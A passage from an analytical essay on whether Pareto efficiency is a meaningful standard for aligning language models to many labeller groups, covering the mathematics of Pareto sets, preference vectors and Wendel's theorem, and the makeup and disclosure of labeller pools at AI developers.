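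The threshold rises by only two groups each time the number of candidates doubles, so it is about 20 groups for 1,000 candidates and 40 for a million. Combining ordinary demographic categories quickly produces more groups than this. If the groups' preferences were unrelated, a developer who started with three age bands would find about 14 of 100 candidates efficient. Splitting each band by two genders makes six groups and raises the number to 59. Splitting each of those by four ethnic categories makes 24 groups, and the chance that any of the 100 candidates is dominated is then below 0.1%. The developer would need about 4,000 candidates before expecting to eliminate one.

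If each labeller is a separate objective and the pool has 40 people with unrelated preferences, the developer would need about a million candidates to expect even one case where a candidate dominates another.

### Candidates built from shared features

The model treats every candidate as an independent draw, but real answers share features, and a group that likes one short answer will tend to like others. This could keep the Pareto set small. In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) tested candidates with shared features using NK-landscapes, artificial problems in which each candidate is a string of N yes-or-no settings. K is the number of other settings that affect each setting's value.

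Allmendinger and colleagues mostly used ten settings and K = 0, so the settings did not interact. For a language model, the settings might be features such as whether an answer has headings, gives an example or uses formal language. Ten such features give 2^10 = 1,024 possible answers. For each feature, each objective assigns one random value between 0 and 1 to having it and another to lacking it. An answer's score on that objective is the average of its ten values. They generated 30 such problems at random and counted the efficient answers in each. Under 5% of answers were efficient with two objectives, about half with seven, and over 99% with twenty.

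These figures are close to those for unrelated candidates. For 1,024 candidates, the recurrence gives 40% with seven groups, and twenty groups is exactly the threshold at which about one candidate should be dominated. In this experiment, shared features barely reduced the size of the Pareto set.

Goyal and Rademacher (2011), in *Lower Bounds for the Average and Smoothed Number of Pareto Optima*, proved that the number of efficient candidates must grow in problems of this kind. If there are n yes-or-no features and d groups, and each group is as likely to value a feature as to dislike it by the same amount, the expected number of efficient combinations is at least

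((n − 1) / (2(d − 1)))^(d − 1).

With 101 features, this is 50 for two groups, 625 for three and more than 24,000 for five. These are tiny shares of the 2^101 possible combinations, so the theorem doesn't imply that the Pareto set will include nearly all of them. It does show that the number left for a developer who could search every combination grows rapidly as groups are added. Both results also depend on groups being as likely to dislike a feature as to like it, which is plausible for formality but not for factual accuracy.

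### Noise has the same effect

Even complete agreement between groups may not keep the Pareto set small if the developer has to estimate their preferences. Suppose 20 groups all prefer A to B, and the developer independently has a 90% chance of estimating each group's preference correctly. The chance that A appears to dominate B is then 0.9^20, or about 12%. The other 88% of the time, at least one group appears to prefer B, so A doesn't eliminate B.

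If 60% of each group prefers A, a majority vote of 41 randomly chosen members of one group has about a 90% chance of picking A. For a 95% chance that the votes in all 20 groups pick A, the developer would need about 190 labellers per group, or 3,800 altogether.

Suppose a developer unknowingly tests 100 copies of the same model, using different labellers for each group. The scores differ only by chance, independently in each group, so the model of unrelated preferences applies exactly if the scores are fine enough to avoid ties. With ten groups, about 94 of the 100 copies would be in the sample Pareto set. A large Pareto set is therefore poor evidence that groups want different things.

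One remedy is to ignore differences that could easily be due to chance. *PerfArena* (2026), which compares language models by the efficiency of the code they write, treats differences that aren't statistically significant as ties. One model dominates another if it is significantly better on at least one measure and significantly worse on none. This produces small Pareto sets. On one collection of programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra dominated ten of the other twelve models.

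The rule is riskier when the objectives are groups of people, since a difference can fail to reach significance just because a group has few labellers. Suppose B is significantly better than A in one large group, and all five labellers in a small group prefer A. Five labellers with no real preference would all choose the same answer 1 time in 16, or 6.25% of the time. This is above the usual 5% limit, so the small group's unanimous preference for A would count as a tie, and B would dominate A. The rule stops noise from protecting bad candidates, but it also removes the protection the Pareto standard gives small groups.

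### What membership tells a developer

If the groups' preferences really conflict, no change would suit all of them, and a Pareto set that contains nearly every candidate is correct. But such a set excludes almost nothing, so learning that a candidate belongs to it tells a developer almost nothing about that candidate. A candidate picked at random has a 94% chance of being efficient with ten unrelated groups, compared with 5% with two.

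This makes "efficient for ten groups" an easier standard to meet than "efficient for two", although it sounds more demanding. A developer who wants to call a model Pareto efficient can usually make the claim true by dividing the labellers into more groups. A report that a model is efficient should therefore include the number of candidates and the number that were efficient.

Finding that one candidate dominates another, however, becomes stronger evidence of agreement as groups are added. If 24 groups had unrelated preferences, they would all favour A over B only about once in 17 million comparisons, so dominance would almost certainly reflect something the groups agree on. But such cases may be too rare to be useful, and each extra group increases the number of votes needed to find them. Shan and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of votes needed to identify a Pareto set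 reliably grows roughly in proportion to the number of objectives. In that case, going from 5 groups to 24 would take about five times as many votes and produce a set that excludes fewer candidates.

The same problem can stall training. In *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) train language models on tasks with several automatic checks, such as writing programs that must pass several tests. The model writes eight programs for each coding task, and the method learns only from pairs in which one program passes every test the other passes and at least one more. This produced more fully correct programs than the usual rewards did, but Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that the method learns nothing from a set of responses if none dominates another. If ten groups with unrelated preferences replaced the tests, this would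 happen for about 95% of prompts.

### Ranking the efficient candidates

Engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did, because designing something like an aircraft engine can involve eight or more objectives. The field of many-objective optimisation has produced several ways to rank candidates when none dominates another. Corne and Knowles (2007) compared some of the main ones in *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation*, and each relies on a judgement about which gains matter more.

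Suppose three candidates satisfy the following percentages of five groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Y | 95 | 45 | 45 | 55 | 55 |
| Z | 35 | 55 | 55 | 60 | 60 |

All three are efficient, and the choice between them depends on the method:

- **Average score** picks Y, which satisfies 59% on average, against 54% for X and 53% for Z. This lets a large gain for group 1 outweigh smaller losses for groups 2 and 3.
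- **Average rank** picks Z, which is first for two groups, second for two and third for one. This ignores the size of every gain and loss, including the 60 points that group 1 loses if the developer chooses Z over Y.
- **Rescaled scores** also pick Z. In each group, the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1 before the scores are added, so group 4's 10-point range counts for as much as group 1's 60-point range.
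- **The "favour" relation** prefers whichever candidate is better for more groups. Here X beats Z, Z beats Y and Y beats X, so there is no winner.
- **K-optimality** asks how many groups can be left out before a candidate might be dominated. This favours candidates that no large set of groups would all exchange for the same rival. X and Z tie, because three groups prefer Y to X and three prefer X to Z, but four prefer Z to Y.
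- **The worst-off group's score** picks X, which satisfies at least half of every group. This gives no weight to gains for anyone else.

Some of these methods are also sensitive to changes that seem irrelevant. If the developer removes Y from the list, X has the best average rank instead of Z, although nobody's opinion of X or Z has changed. If the developer instead splits group 1 into two groups with the same scores, all three candidates tie on average rank. When a method counts groups equally, whoever defines the groups has a lot of power over the result.

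Corne and Knowles tested how well several of these rankings guided an automated search on routing and scheduling problems with 5 to 20 objectives. Average rank usually worked best. The favour relation often produced so many cycles that it hardly distinguished between candidates. Adding up rescaled scores did worse than choosing at random in many tests, which they attribute to its preference for compromises in the middle of the Pareto set. With many strongly conflicting objectives, no method beat random choice. But they judged each method by how good a Pareto set the search found, so average rank's success is not evidence that it treats groups fairly.

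Yamashita and colleagues trained a small model to write a program that replaces multiples of 3 with one word, multiples of 11 with another, and multiples of both with a third. They tested the programs on the numbers from 1 to 60, of which only 33 is a multiple of both. When the reward was the share of tests passed, the programs at one point in training passed 98% of tests on average but handled 33 correctly only 0.03% of the time. Training on dominance instead raised the success rate on 33 to 99%. If the tests were groups of users, the first model would score very well on average while failing one group almost every time.

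Dominance worked with 60 objectives because many of the tests passed or failed together, and because some programs passed all of them. When groups of people want incompatible things, no candidate can satisfy everyone, so a developer has to decide how to weigh the groups. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that methods with a weight for each objective need more weights as objectives are added, and that methods that compare the importance of every pair of objectives need far more judgements. With 24 groups, a developer would have to set 24 weights or make 276 comparisons.

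## How far shared preferences keep the Pareto set small

Nearly everyone wants answers that are correct and easy to follow, so twenty groups may have only two or three real conflicts between them. The Pareto set may then be much smaller than the one calculated by treating their preferences as unrelated. Engineers have long made use of such overlaps. Corne and Knowles describe earlier methods that drop an objective if it is highly correlated with another, or that look for a small set of objectives that leaves every case of dominance unchanged. The size of the smallest such set can serve as the effective number of conflicts. If it is small, a pool of thousands of labellers may behave like a pool of a few.

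### Preferences as vectors

The linear model of Wojtowicz and colleagues shows when this happens. It describes each answer by k features, such as how concise or formal the answer is. A person's preference is a vector of k weights, one for each feature.

A model's effect is also a list of k numbers, its impact vector. For each feature, the impact records how much more of it users get than if the model had chosen between two possible answers at random. If α is the difference between the two answers' features and p is the probability that the model gives the first one, then

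impact = the average of (p − 1/2) × α over the questions that users ask.

A person's welfare is the inner product of the two vectors, which is the sum of each weight times the matching impact. Suppose Ana gives conciseness a weight of 2 and formality a weight of −1, while Ben's weights are 1 and −4. A model with an impact of 0.3 on conciseness and 0.1 on formality gives Ana a welfare of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and Ben 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so Ben would be better off with random choices.

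A person gains from replacing one model with another if their vector has a positive inner product with the new model's impact minus the old one's, and loses if the inner product is negative. The new model dominates the old one if nobody loses and at least one person gains. Only the direction of a person's vector matters here, not its length.

### People who add nothing

Suppose Chloe's vector is twice Ana's plus Ben's. Her gain from any change is then twice Ana's gain plus Ben's. If neither of them loses, Chloe doesn't either, and if the change makes no difference to them, it makes none to her. Adding her to the pool therefore doesn't change which options dominate which. The same is true of anyone whose vector is a nonnegative combination of other people's, meaning a sum of their vectors with no negative multipliers.

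Elimination carries over to users outside the labeller pool if every user's vector is a nonnegative combination of the labellers' vectors. In that case, a candidate that dominates another for the labellers also dominates it for all users. The condition fails for a user who cares about something no labeller cares about, such as whether screen-reading software can handle the layout.

Even if two people's preference vectors are highly correlated, dropping one of them would hide some disagreements. Two vectors 10 degrees apart have a correlation of about 0.98, but if changes are equally likely in every direction, the two people disagree about one change in 18.

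With two features, if everyone's vectors lie within half of the plane, the two outermost people determine whether one candidate dominates another, so the effective number of conflicts is at most two even with a million labellers. With three features there is no such limit. Suppose everyone gives clarity a weight of 1, and their tastes in length and formality are spread around a circle. Then nobody's vector is a nonnegative combination of the others', so each new labeller can keep a candidate in the Pareto set that would otherwise be dominated, even though everyone agrees about clarity.

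### When no change suits everyone

The impacts that models can have form a solid shape centred on zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every actual model lies inside it and approaches the surface only as its choices become completely predictable. From inside the shape, a small step in any direction is possible. A change that benefits someone and harms nobody therefore exists if there is a direction with which nobody's vector has a negative inner product and at least one person's has a positive one. That is, all the vectors must lie in one half-space, which is a flat boundary through zero and everything on one side of it, and at least one must lie off the boundary.

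If the vectors meet this condition, every actual model is dominated, though perhaps only by an almost identical one. If they don't, every change that helps someone harms someone else. This applies to switching between any two models, so no model dominates another and all of them are efficient, including one that chooses at random and even one designed to minimize total welfare.

A few people are enough to rule out every common improvement. Two will do if their vectors are exact opposites. Without exact opposites, three can be enough when there are two features, such as one person who wants longer answers, one who wants more formal answers, and one who wants shorter, less formal answers. With k features, any pool that rules out all common improvements contains a group of at most k + 1 people who rule them out by themselves. With 15 features, the effective number of conflicts in such a pool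 is therefore at most 16, even if the pool has thousands of members. The objection is right that most of those members are redundant, but the remaining few are enough to make every model efficient. Training more candidates won't produce a dominated one either, whereas with unrelated preferences a long enough list would eventually include one.

### Wendel's theorem

In 1963, the mathematician J. G. Wendel answered a question equivalent to how many randomly chosen labellers this would take. He assumed that each person is as likely to have a given vector as its exact opposite, and that no k of the vectors are linearly dependent, as they would be if two people had identical preferences. Under these assumptions, the probability that N vectors in k dimensions share a half-space equals the probability of getting at most k − 1 heads in N − 1 fair coin tosses. *Another look at threshold phenomena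 for random cones* (Hug and Schneider, 2021) gives the result in this form.

*From bocce to positivity* (2014) sketches a version of Wendel's proof, which runs as follows in terms of people:

1. Imagine that each of the N people might equally well have had the opposite preference. This gives 2^N combinations of preferences, all equally likely.
2. Any change divides the people into winners and losers. If the losers had the opposite preferences, everyone would win. So each way in which a change can divide the people corresponds to one combination with a common improvement.
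3. Each person's vector defines a boundary between the changes that person likes and dislikes. The N boundaries cut the space of possible changes into regions, and each region divides the people differently.
4. The probability is therefore the number of regions divided by 2^N.

With three people and two features, the boundaries are three lines through a point, which cut the plane into six regions. There are eight combinations, so the probability is 6/8, or 75%. With 15 features, the formula gives:

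| Labellers | Chance that some change benefits everyone |
|---|---|
| 15 or fewer | 100% |
| 20 | 99.0% |
| 25 | 84.6% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 35 | 19.6% |
| 40 | 5.4% |
| 50 | 0.2% |
| 60 | 0.003% |

The chance that a common improvement exists is always even when there are twice as many people as features. It drops steeply around that point. According to *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023), the width of the drop grows only with the square root of the number of features. For a pool of 40, the size of InstructGPT's, a common improvement probably would not exist with 15 features but almost certainly would with 100.

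These are the chances that a common improvement exists. Finding one is much harder. For any given pair of models, each person is as likely to lose as to gain from a switch, just as with unrelated preferences. The chance that all 30 people gain is about one in a billion.

### Lopsided preferences and careless labellers

Wendel's assumption that preferences are symmetric is unrealistic, because it implies that a person is as likely to want unclear answers as clear ones. If everyone gives clarity some positive weight, making answers clearer without changing anything else benefits everyone, however large the pool. This is the strongest version of the objection, and the linear model supports it.

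But actual candidates rarely differ in only one respect. Suppose everyone gives correctness a weight of 1, and a new model scores 0.2 higher on correctness and 0.1 higher on length. Someone with a weight of −3 on length gains 0.2 and loses 0.3, so the new model doesn't dominate the old one. It would dominate only if nobody gave length a weight below −2. Shared preferences therefore eliminate candidates that are much worse on what everyone values, but do little to separate candidates that are about equally correct, which are the ones a developer is likely to be choosing between.

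When preferences are lopsided, the change that the fewest users oppose matters most. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) extends Wendel's question to such preferences, which lack the symmetry he assumed. If even the least-opposed change hurts 1% of users, a random pool of 40 has a 67% chance of including none of them. That change would then seem to benefit everyone, when in fact no change benefits all users. A pool of 1,000 would almost certainly include someone who loses.

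A single labeller can also remove every common improvement. Suppose a labeller's vector is the exact opposite of everyone else's average. Any change that helps some of the others and harms none of them raises their average welfare, so it must harm this labeller. The Pareto standard treats this labeller the same way whether they have sincere but very unusual tastes or have average tastes and confused the two buttons.

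Labellers who click at random cause a similar problem. Wendel's symmetry assumption is realistic for them because random clicks are as likely to produce any set of answers as its opposite. *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (2026) states the theorem in a form that requires only this symmetry, so the random clickers need not all have answered the same number of questions. With 15 features, 60 random clickers would almost certainly rule out every common improvement, even if thousands of careful labellers agreed completely. Random clicking usually produces a short vector, which has little effect on total welfare, but dominance ignores length, so these labellers count as much as anyone else in a Pareto check.

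### Evidence from four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a vector to each person in four datasets of real choices. The dataset closest to ordinary chatbot use is Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 comparisons of language-model responses by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Wojtowicz and colleagues used data from the 2,387 people with at least 20 responses.

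In the kidney data, people chose which of two patients should receive a transplant. In the food data, 19 people involved with a food charity chose which organisation should receive a donation. Moral Machine is a large online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

| Dataset | Features | Choices per person | Choices per feature | Average majority | Accuracy on new choices |
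|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 480 | 96 | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Food distribution | 7 | 45 | 6 | 76.0% | 79.5% |
| Community Alignment | 15 | 57 | 4 | 80.0% | 74.5% |
| Moral Machine | 20 | 69 | 3 | 70.5% | 60.1% |

The average majority is the share of people whose fitted vectors place them on the larger side of a typical comparison. The last column shows how often a person's vector predicted choices left out of the fitting.

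In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about the direction of each preference and disagreed about its strength. For instance, they might all favour patients who have waited longer but differ on how much an extra year should count. If that agreement were complete, everyone would benefit from a change that improved one feature and left the others alone. In Community Alignment and Moral Machine, many people had weights with opposite signs, so they disagreed about whether a given change was an improvement.

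People who agree about direction can still make different choices. The average majority was smaller for food distribution than for Community Alignment, even though people in the food data mostly agreed about direction. For example, two people may both favour nearby recipients and recipients in poor areas, but choose differently between a nearby organisation in a richer area and a distant one in a poorer area.

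This comparison between datasets is flawed because the two with the most disagreement about direction also have the fewest choices per feature, and a weight estimated from little data can easily have the wrong sign. Moral Machine is the clearest case. Its fitted vectors had a log loss of 1.005 on new choices, worse than the 0.693 from giving every option a 50% chance (log loss penalises confident mistakes, and lower is better). Some of the apparent conflict in that dataset is therefore probably noise. The Community Alignment vectors scored 0.512, so they contain real information about people's preferences but are far from exact.

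Other evidence suggests that much of the conflict over chatbot answers is real. In a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues asked nationally representative samples in the same five countries, totalling 15,000 people, to choose between answers written to express different values. Both traditional and secular answers had substantial support within every country. People also differed over whether answers should emphasise security or self-expression.

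### Who loses

The utilitarian rule, which maximises total welfare, and ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels, can harm different people. The utilitarian rule harms people whose vectors point against the model's impact, which follows the average vector. Longer vectors affect that average more, so a few people with strong preferences can outweigh many with weak ones.

If the training questions match the ones users ask, a model trained on the labellers' pooled choices has the same average effect as picking a random labeller for each question and following that person's choice. When labellers choose consistently, the strength of their preferences hardly matters, and the people most likely to lose are those who are in the minority on the questions they care about most.

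For example, suppose formality is the only feature, and three people give it weights of 3, −1 and −1. The utilitarian rule always picks the more formal answer, because the weights add up to +1, so the second and third people lose. Under pooling, two of the three labellers choose the less formal answer, so the model gives that answer two-thirds of the time, and the first person loses.

Both rules left some people in Community Alignment worse off than random choices would have, so neither model Pareto-dominates one that chooses at random, even though both do much better in total. The explicit limits on harm that Wojtowicz and colleagues derive would protect these people but would lower the total.

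Wojtowicz and colleagues do not report whether any change would benefit all 2,387 people. One could easily check by maximising total welfare, on the condition that nobody does worse than with random choices, and seeing whether the result is above zero. With so many imprecise vectors, the result would probably be zero, but it would be hard to tell whether real conflict or noise was the cause.

### What 15 features may hide

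The choice of features matters a great deal here. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), a language model reads pairs of responses, suggests reasons why someone might prefer each one, and groups the reasons into a short list of features. For language-model responses, the list includes conciseness, structure, clarity, emotional resonance, creativity and formality, but not factual accuracy. The model's instructions are to avoid general judgements of quality and to choose features "that different people value differently".

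This is sensible if the aim is to tell people apart, but the results can't be used to test the objection that people agree about correctness, because the method is designed to exclude the kind of feature on which they would agree. If everyone gives accuracy a positive weight, adding it to the list would put all 2,387 vectors in one half-space. The conclusion would switch from "every model may be efficient" to "every actual model is dominated", although nobody's preferences had changed.

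If the weights are exact, leaving out features can hide a common improvement but can't create one, because a change that benefits everyone on the 15 features still does so if the other features stay the same. But two actual models may differ on the missing features, so one may appear to dominate the other when it doesn't. For example, the list has no feature for religious or secular content, although Zhang and colleagues found that people disagree about it. The 15 features capture only about 6% of the variation between responses, as measured by embeddings (numerical representations of their text). Wojtowicz and colleagues call the list a convenience for exposition and do not claim that 15 features are enough in practice.

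The model also assumes that every extra unit of a feature is worth the same, so someone who likes detail can never have too much. Squared terms would allow for a preferred middle level. In Community Alignment, adding them raised accuracy from 74.5% to 77.3% but worsened the log loss, and they helped only 1,079 of the 2,387 people. If many people prefer a middle level, whether they agree on a change depends on the starting point. Everyone might welcome cutting a 5,000-word answer to 1,000 words and then disagree about cutting it to 300.

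Measured agreement also depends on which answers people compare. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues told a language model to generate responses that "represent diverse values", which probably produced more disagreement than ordinary responses would have. They did this because ordinary responses were too similar. When models produced four answers to the same question in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. Asking for diverse values raised this to 60%. Labellers who see only the usual answers may appear to agree because the answers some of them would prefer were never offered.

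## Who the labellers at AI laboratories are

Developers generally hire their labellers instead of drawing them at random from their users. A hired pool reflects who looks for work online, who accepts the pay and who passes the developer's tests. Hiring more people this way does not make the pool more like the users.

### The pools of 2020 to 2022

OpenAI found the InstructGPT contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants on four criteria: how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, how often they ranked answers as the researchers did, how well they answered sensitive prompts themselves, and which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The first two had a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. The company could not legally hire by demographic criteria, so it relied mainly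 on the fourth criterion to cover different groups.

Only 19 of the roughly 40 contractors answered a voluntary survey about their backgrounds. The nationality percentages correspond to four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries.

Anthropic's pool from the same year looked quite different. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives the backgrounds of 115 general crowdworkers and 28 "select" workers, who received more advanced instructions.

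| | InstructGPT contractors | Anthropic, general | Anthropic, select |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 19 | 115 | 28 |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| 55 or older | 5% | 16% | 0% |
| With a degree | 89% | 64% | 71% |
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |

If younger and older people wanted different things from an answer, a candidate could easily win in one company's pool and lose in the other's. None of Anthropic's general workers was under 25, and none of the OpenAI respondents was over 64. Only one general worker and one select worker at Anthropic reported difficulty seeing, so at most two people in those groups might have noticed a layout that screen-reading software can't handle.

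The number of people in a pool can also overstate how many of them shaped the data. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 324 US crowdworkers whom Anthropic paid to provoke harmful behaviour from its models. About 50 of them produced some 80% of the attacks. A common measure of concentration divides 1 by the sum of everyone's squared shares, which gives the number of equal contributors who would make a dataset just as concentrated. Here that number is about 77 if those 50 people contributed equally among themselves and the other 274 did too, and lower otherwise.

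Other developers acknowledged similar gaps. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI's labellers for an earlier project came from a range of backgrounds but were more likely to be White and American. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on an early chatbot, says that the crowdworkers might not fully reflect the chatbot's users and included too many people aged 25 to 34.

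### What developers disclose now

Developers now publish long reports on their models but very little about their labellers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) covers one model in two configurations and has more than 200 pages, but its section on crowd workers is a single paragraph. Anthropic writes that it hires these workers through data work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to make its models misbehave, and that the platforms must meet its standards on pay and working conditions. The paragraph doesn't include the number of workers or their countries, languages, ages or levels of education. Anthropic describes the model as multilingual, so it would be useful to know which languages the labellers speak.

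The same report gives more detail about people in other roles. For one test of biological design, Anthropic compared the model with 57 people from the leading edge of the US machine learning and biology job market. For another exercise, it recruited five PhD biologists.

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys public documents on six model families from five companies: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama, and Alibaba's Qwen. The documents cover models up to GPT-5, Llama 4 and Qwen 3. One of the survey's ten questions is how each company hires, selects and prepares its labellers. The companies mostly explained what kind of feedback they collected, such as comparisons or edits, but gave limited detail about how they chose and trained labellers or how labellers' backgrounds might affect the data. Chalkidis also criticises recent documents for not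 disclosing how companies collect human feedback.

Chalkidis found that developers rarely specify which goal comes first when helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness conflict. Labels depend on these instructions as well as on the labeller. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeller whose own views stayed the same could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders at the two stages, and a candidate that was Pareto-efficient at one stage might not be at the other.

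When a company publishes nothing about its labeller pool, nobody outside the company can check whether the pool resembles the users. It may well resemble them, but outsiders have to take on trust any claim that the model is efficient "for people".

### What research papers report

Academic researchers leave out much of the same information. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited papers from the main language processing conferences between 2018 and 2025 that mentioned human labelling or evaluation in their titles or abstracts. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted the details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers. On a separate set of 72 tasks, its answers matched the human coders' agreed answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two human coders working separately matched each other (79.2%).

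| Share of tasks for which the paper reports labellers' | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total number | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The figures for education overstate how often papers reported it. The coding rules counted education as reported whenever a paper described its labellers as experts, and 708 of the 894 positive cases since 2022 were counted for this reason. Without those cases, papers reported education for about 10% of tasks.

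Papers gave less detail when people were evaluating models than when they were building datasets. That is unfortunate, because a Pareto claim about models is a claim about an evaluation. The conferences introduced a checklist in 2022 to encourage better reporting, but it produced no clear jump, and the earlier improvement slowed afterwards. The true rates may be lower than the table suggests, since Kunilovskaya and colleagues selected papers that gave human labelling some prominence.

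### Experts, AI feedback and public input

Researchers have also shifted from crowdsourcing towards expert labellers. In the same audit, the share of tasks that relied on crowdsourcing fell from 46.7% before 2022 to 25.0% afterwards, while the share with highly expert labellers rose from 19.2% to 37.2%. These figures describe research papers, and companies may have changed more or less.

Experts label more accurately when there is a right answer, but they are less like users. A doctor comparing two answers about a medicine will notice a wrong dose that most patients would miss. The doctor may also prefer the more technical answer, which most patients would find harder to follow. A single comparison combines both judgements, so the developer can't tell which one determined the doctor's choice.

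Developers have also replaced some human labels with AI feedback, in which a language model compares the answers. Chalkidis says alignment increasingly relies on model-generated data. Coyne calls AI feedback a major trend and cites early studies in which it roughly matched or beat human feedback on benchmarks at a much lower cost. In one version, Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a model judges which answers follow them. Anthropic trained the models in its 2026 report partly on synthetic data from other models, and says the later stages of training aimed at the values in a published constitution.

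With AI feedback, the labels reflect the principles the designers chose and how one model interprets them, not any user's preferences. A Pareto check on these labels could show that a candidate is efficient for those principles as the model interprets them, but not how any person ranks the candidates.

Collective Constitutional AI tries to give the public a say over the general rules. As Coyne describes it, an outside group, chosen for being representative or for some other source of legitimacy, picks the principles instead of the designers. A model still applies them, though, and people who agree on a principle may disagree about how it applies. Everyone in the group might endorse the principle that answers should respect religious belief, yet disagree about whether a particular joke does. Unanimous support for a principle is therefore weak evidence that people would agree about the answers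 a model selects by applying it.

### Coverage error

The available comparisons suggest that labeller pools differ from users in country, language and education. The 18 InstructGPT contractors who seem to have given a nationality came from ten countries, whereas users in 193 countries could give OpenAI feedback by January 2024, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024). Ouyang and colleagues estimated that at least 96% of their data was in English. In Anthropic's red-teaming project, 66% of participants had a degree, compared with 32.9% of people in the US census. However, the census describes Americans in general, and chatbot users may be better educated than average.

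Some users had no chance of being in these pools, for example because they don't read English. The error this causes is called coverage error. Suppose a developer could recruit 40% of its users, and 70% of those people prefer answer A to answer B. Among the other 60% of users, only 40% prefer A. Support for A among all users is then

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52%.

A pool drawn at random from the people the developer can recruit will give a figure close to 70%, and the larger the pool, the closer it will be. With 1,000 labellers, the developer would typically report 70% with a margin of error of 3 points. With 100,000, the margin would be 0.3 points. Both reports would be 18 points too high, and the second would look more trustworthy. In general,

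coverage error = share of users the developer can't recruit × difference in support between the two groups.

Here that is 0.6 × 30 points = 18 points, whatever the size of the pool. A random sample of eight users would have a typical error of slightly less than 18 points, so it would be about as accurate on average as an unlimited number of labellers from the 40%.

Coverage error weakens conclusions from unanimity even more. When 1,500 randomly chosen users all preferred A, the upper bound on dissent was 0.2%. If the developer can recruit from only 40% of users, that bound applies only to those 40%. The other 60% could all prefer B, so the bound for the whole user population is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.002, or about 60.1%. With 40 labellers instead of 1,500, it is 62.9%, so hiring the other 1,460 lowers the bound by less than three percentage points.

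Testing a model on held-out labellers doesn't reveal who is missing from the original pool if both groups are recruited the same way. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on labellers who had produced none of its training data, but they hired them through the same vendors as the original labellers. Both groups therefore excluded anyone those vendors couldn't reach.

Collecting feedback inside the product is a better remedy because users in every country where the product is available can respond. But most users may never click a feedback button, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. People who stopped using the product because it didn't work for them can't respond. If blind users left because they couldn't read the answers, the remaining users' feedback would make the layout look fine.

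### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Survey researchers often correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from under-represented categories. Suppose two-thirds of the people a developer can recruit are graduates, but only one-third of all users are, which is close to the gap between Anthropic's red-teaming workers and the US population. The users in the 52% example might then divide as follows:

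| | Share of users | Prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates the developer can recruit | 26.7% | 80% |
| Graduates it can't recruit | 6.7% | 80% |
| Non-graduates it can recruit | 13.3% | 50% |
| Non-graduates it can't recruit | 53.3% | 35% |

The unweighted pool gives 70%. To match the pool to the users, the developer halves the weight of each graduate and doubles the weight of each non-graduate. The estimate becomes one-third of 80% plus two-thirds of 50%, or 60%. Reweighting removes 10 of the 18 points of error.

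The remaining 8 points come from the non-graduates. The ones the developer can recruit work online and read English well, and they like A more than other non-graduates do. Reweighting would remove the whole error only if, within each category, the people in the pool had the same preferences as the people missing from it. The developer can't check this from the labels, because the missing people supplied none.

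Using more categories may help, but it leaves fewer people in each. If a tenth of users were 65 or older, each of the two people of that age among Anthropic's 115 general workers would have to count as nearly six people. The developer could not correct for users under 25 at all, because the pool has nobody that age. Unequal weights also make estimates less precise. In the example with graduates, a weighted pool of 60 would estimate support about as precisely as an unweighted pool of 40.

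Reweighting labellers doesn't change the sample Pareto set when the check uses individual preferences, as long as every labeller keeps some weight. Counting some labellers twice doesn't change who prefers what. Weights matter only when the objectives are averages, such as the average score in each country.

Coyne distinguishes a representative pool, whose make-up roughly matches the population's, from a diverse one, which contains a wide range of people in any proportions. A developer who wants to know how many users prefer B needs a representative pool. Diversity matters more for a Pareto check, because one labeller who prefers B is enough to stop A from dominating B. Adding one person with a new kind of need might therefore keep a good candidate from being discarded, which adding twenty people like those already in the pool will often fail to do.

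### When labellers need not represent users

A natural reply is that labellers don't have to resemble users, because their job is to recognise good answers. Nobody would check the dose of a medicine by polling patients. The three roles that Coyne distinguishes help to show when this reply works, and what a Pareto claim would mean in each case. The table divides the second role, supplying evidence, in two:

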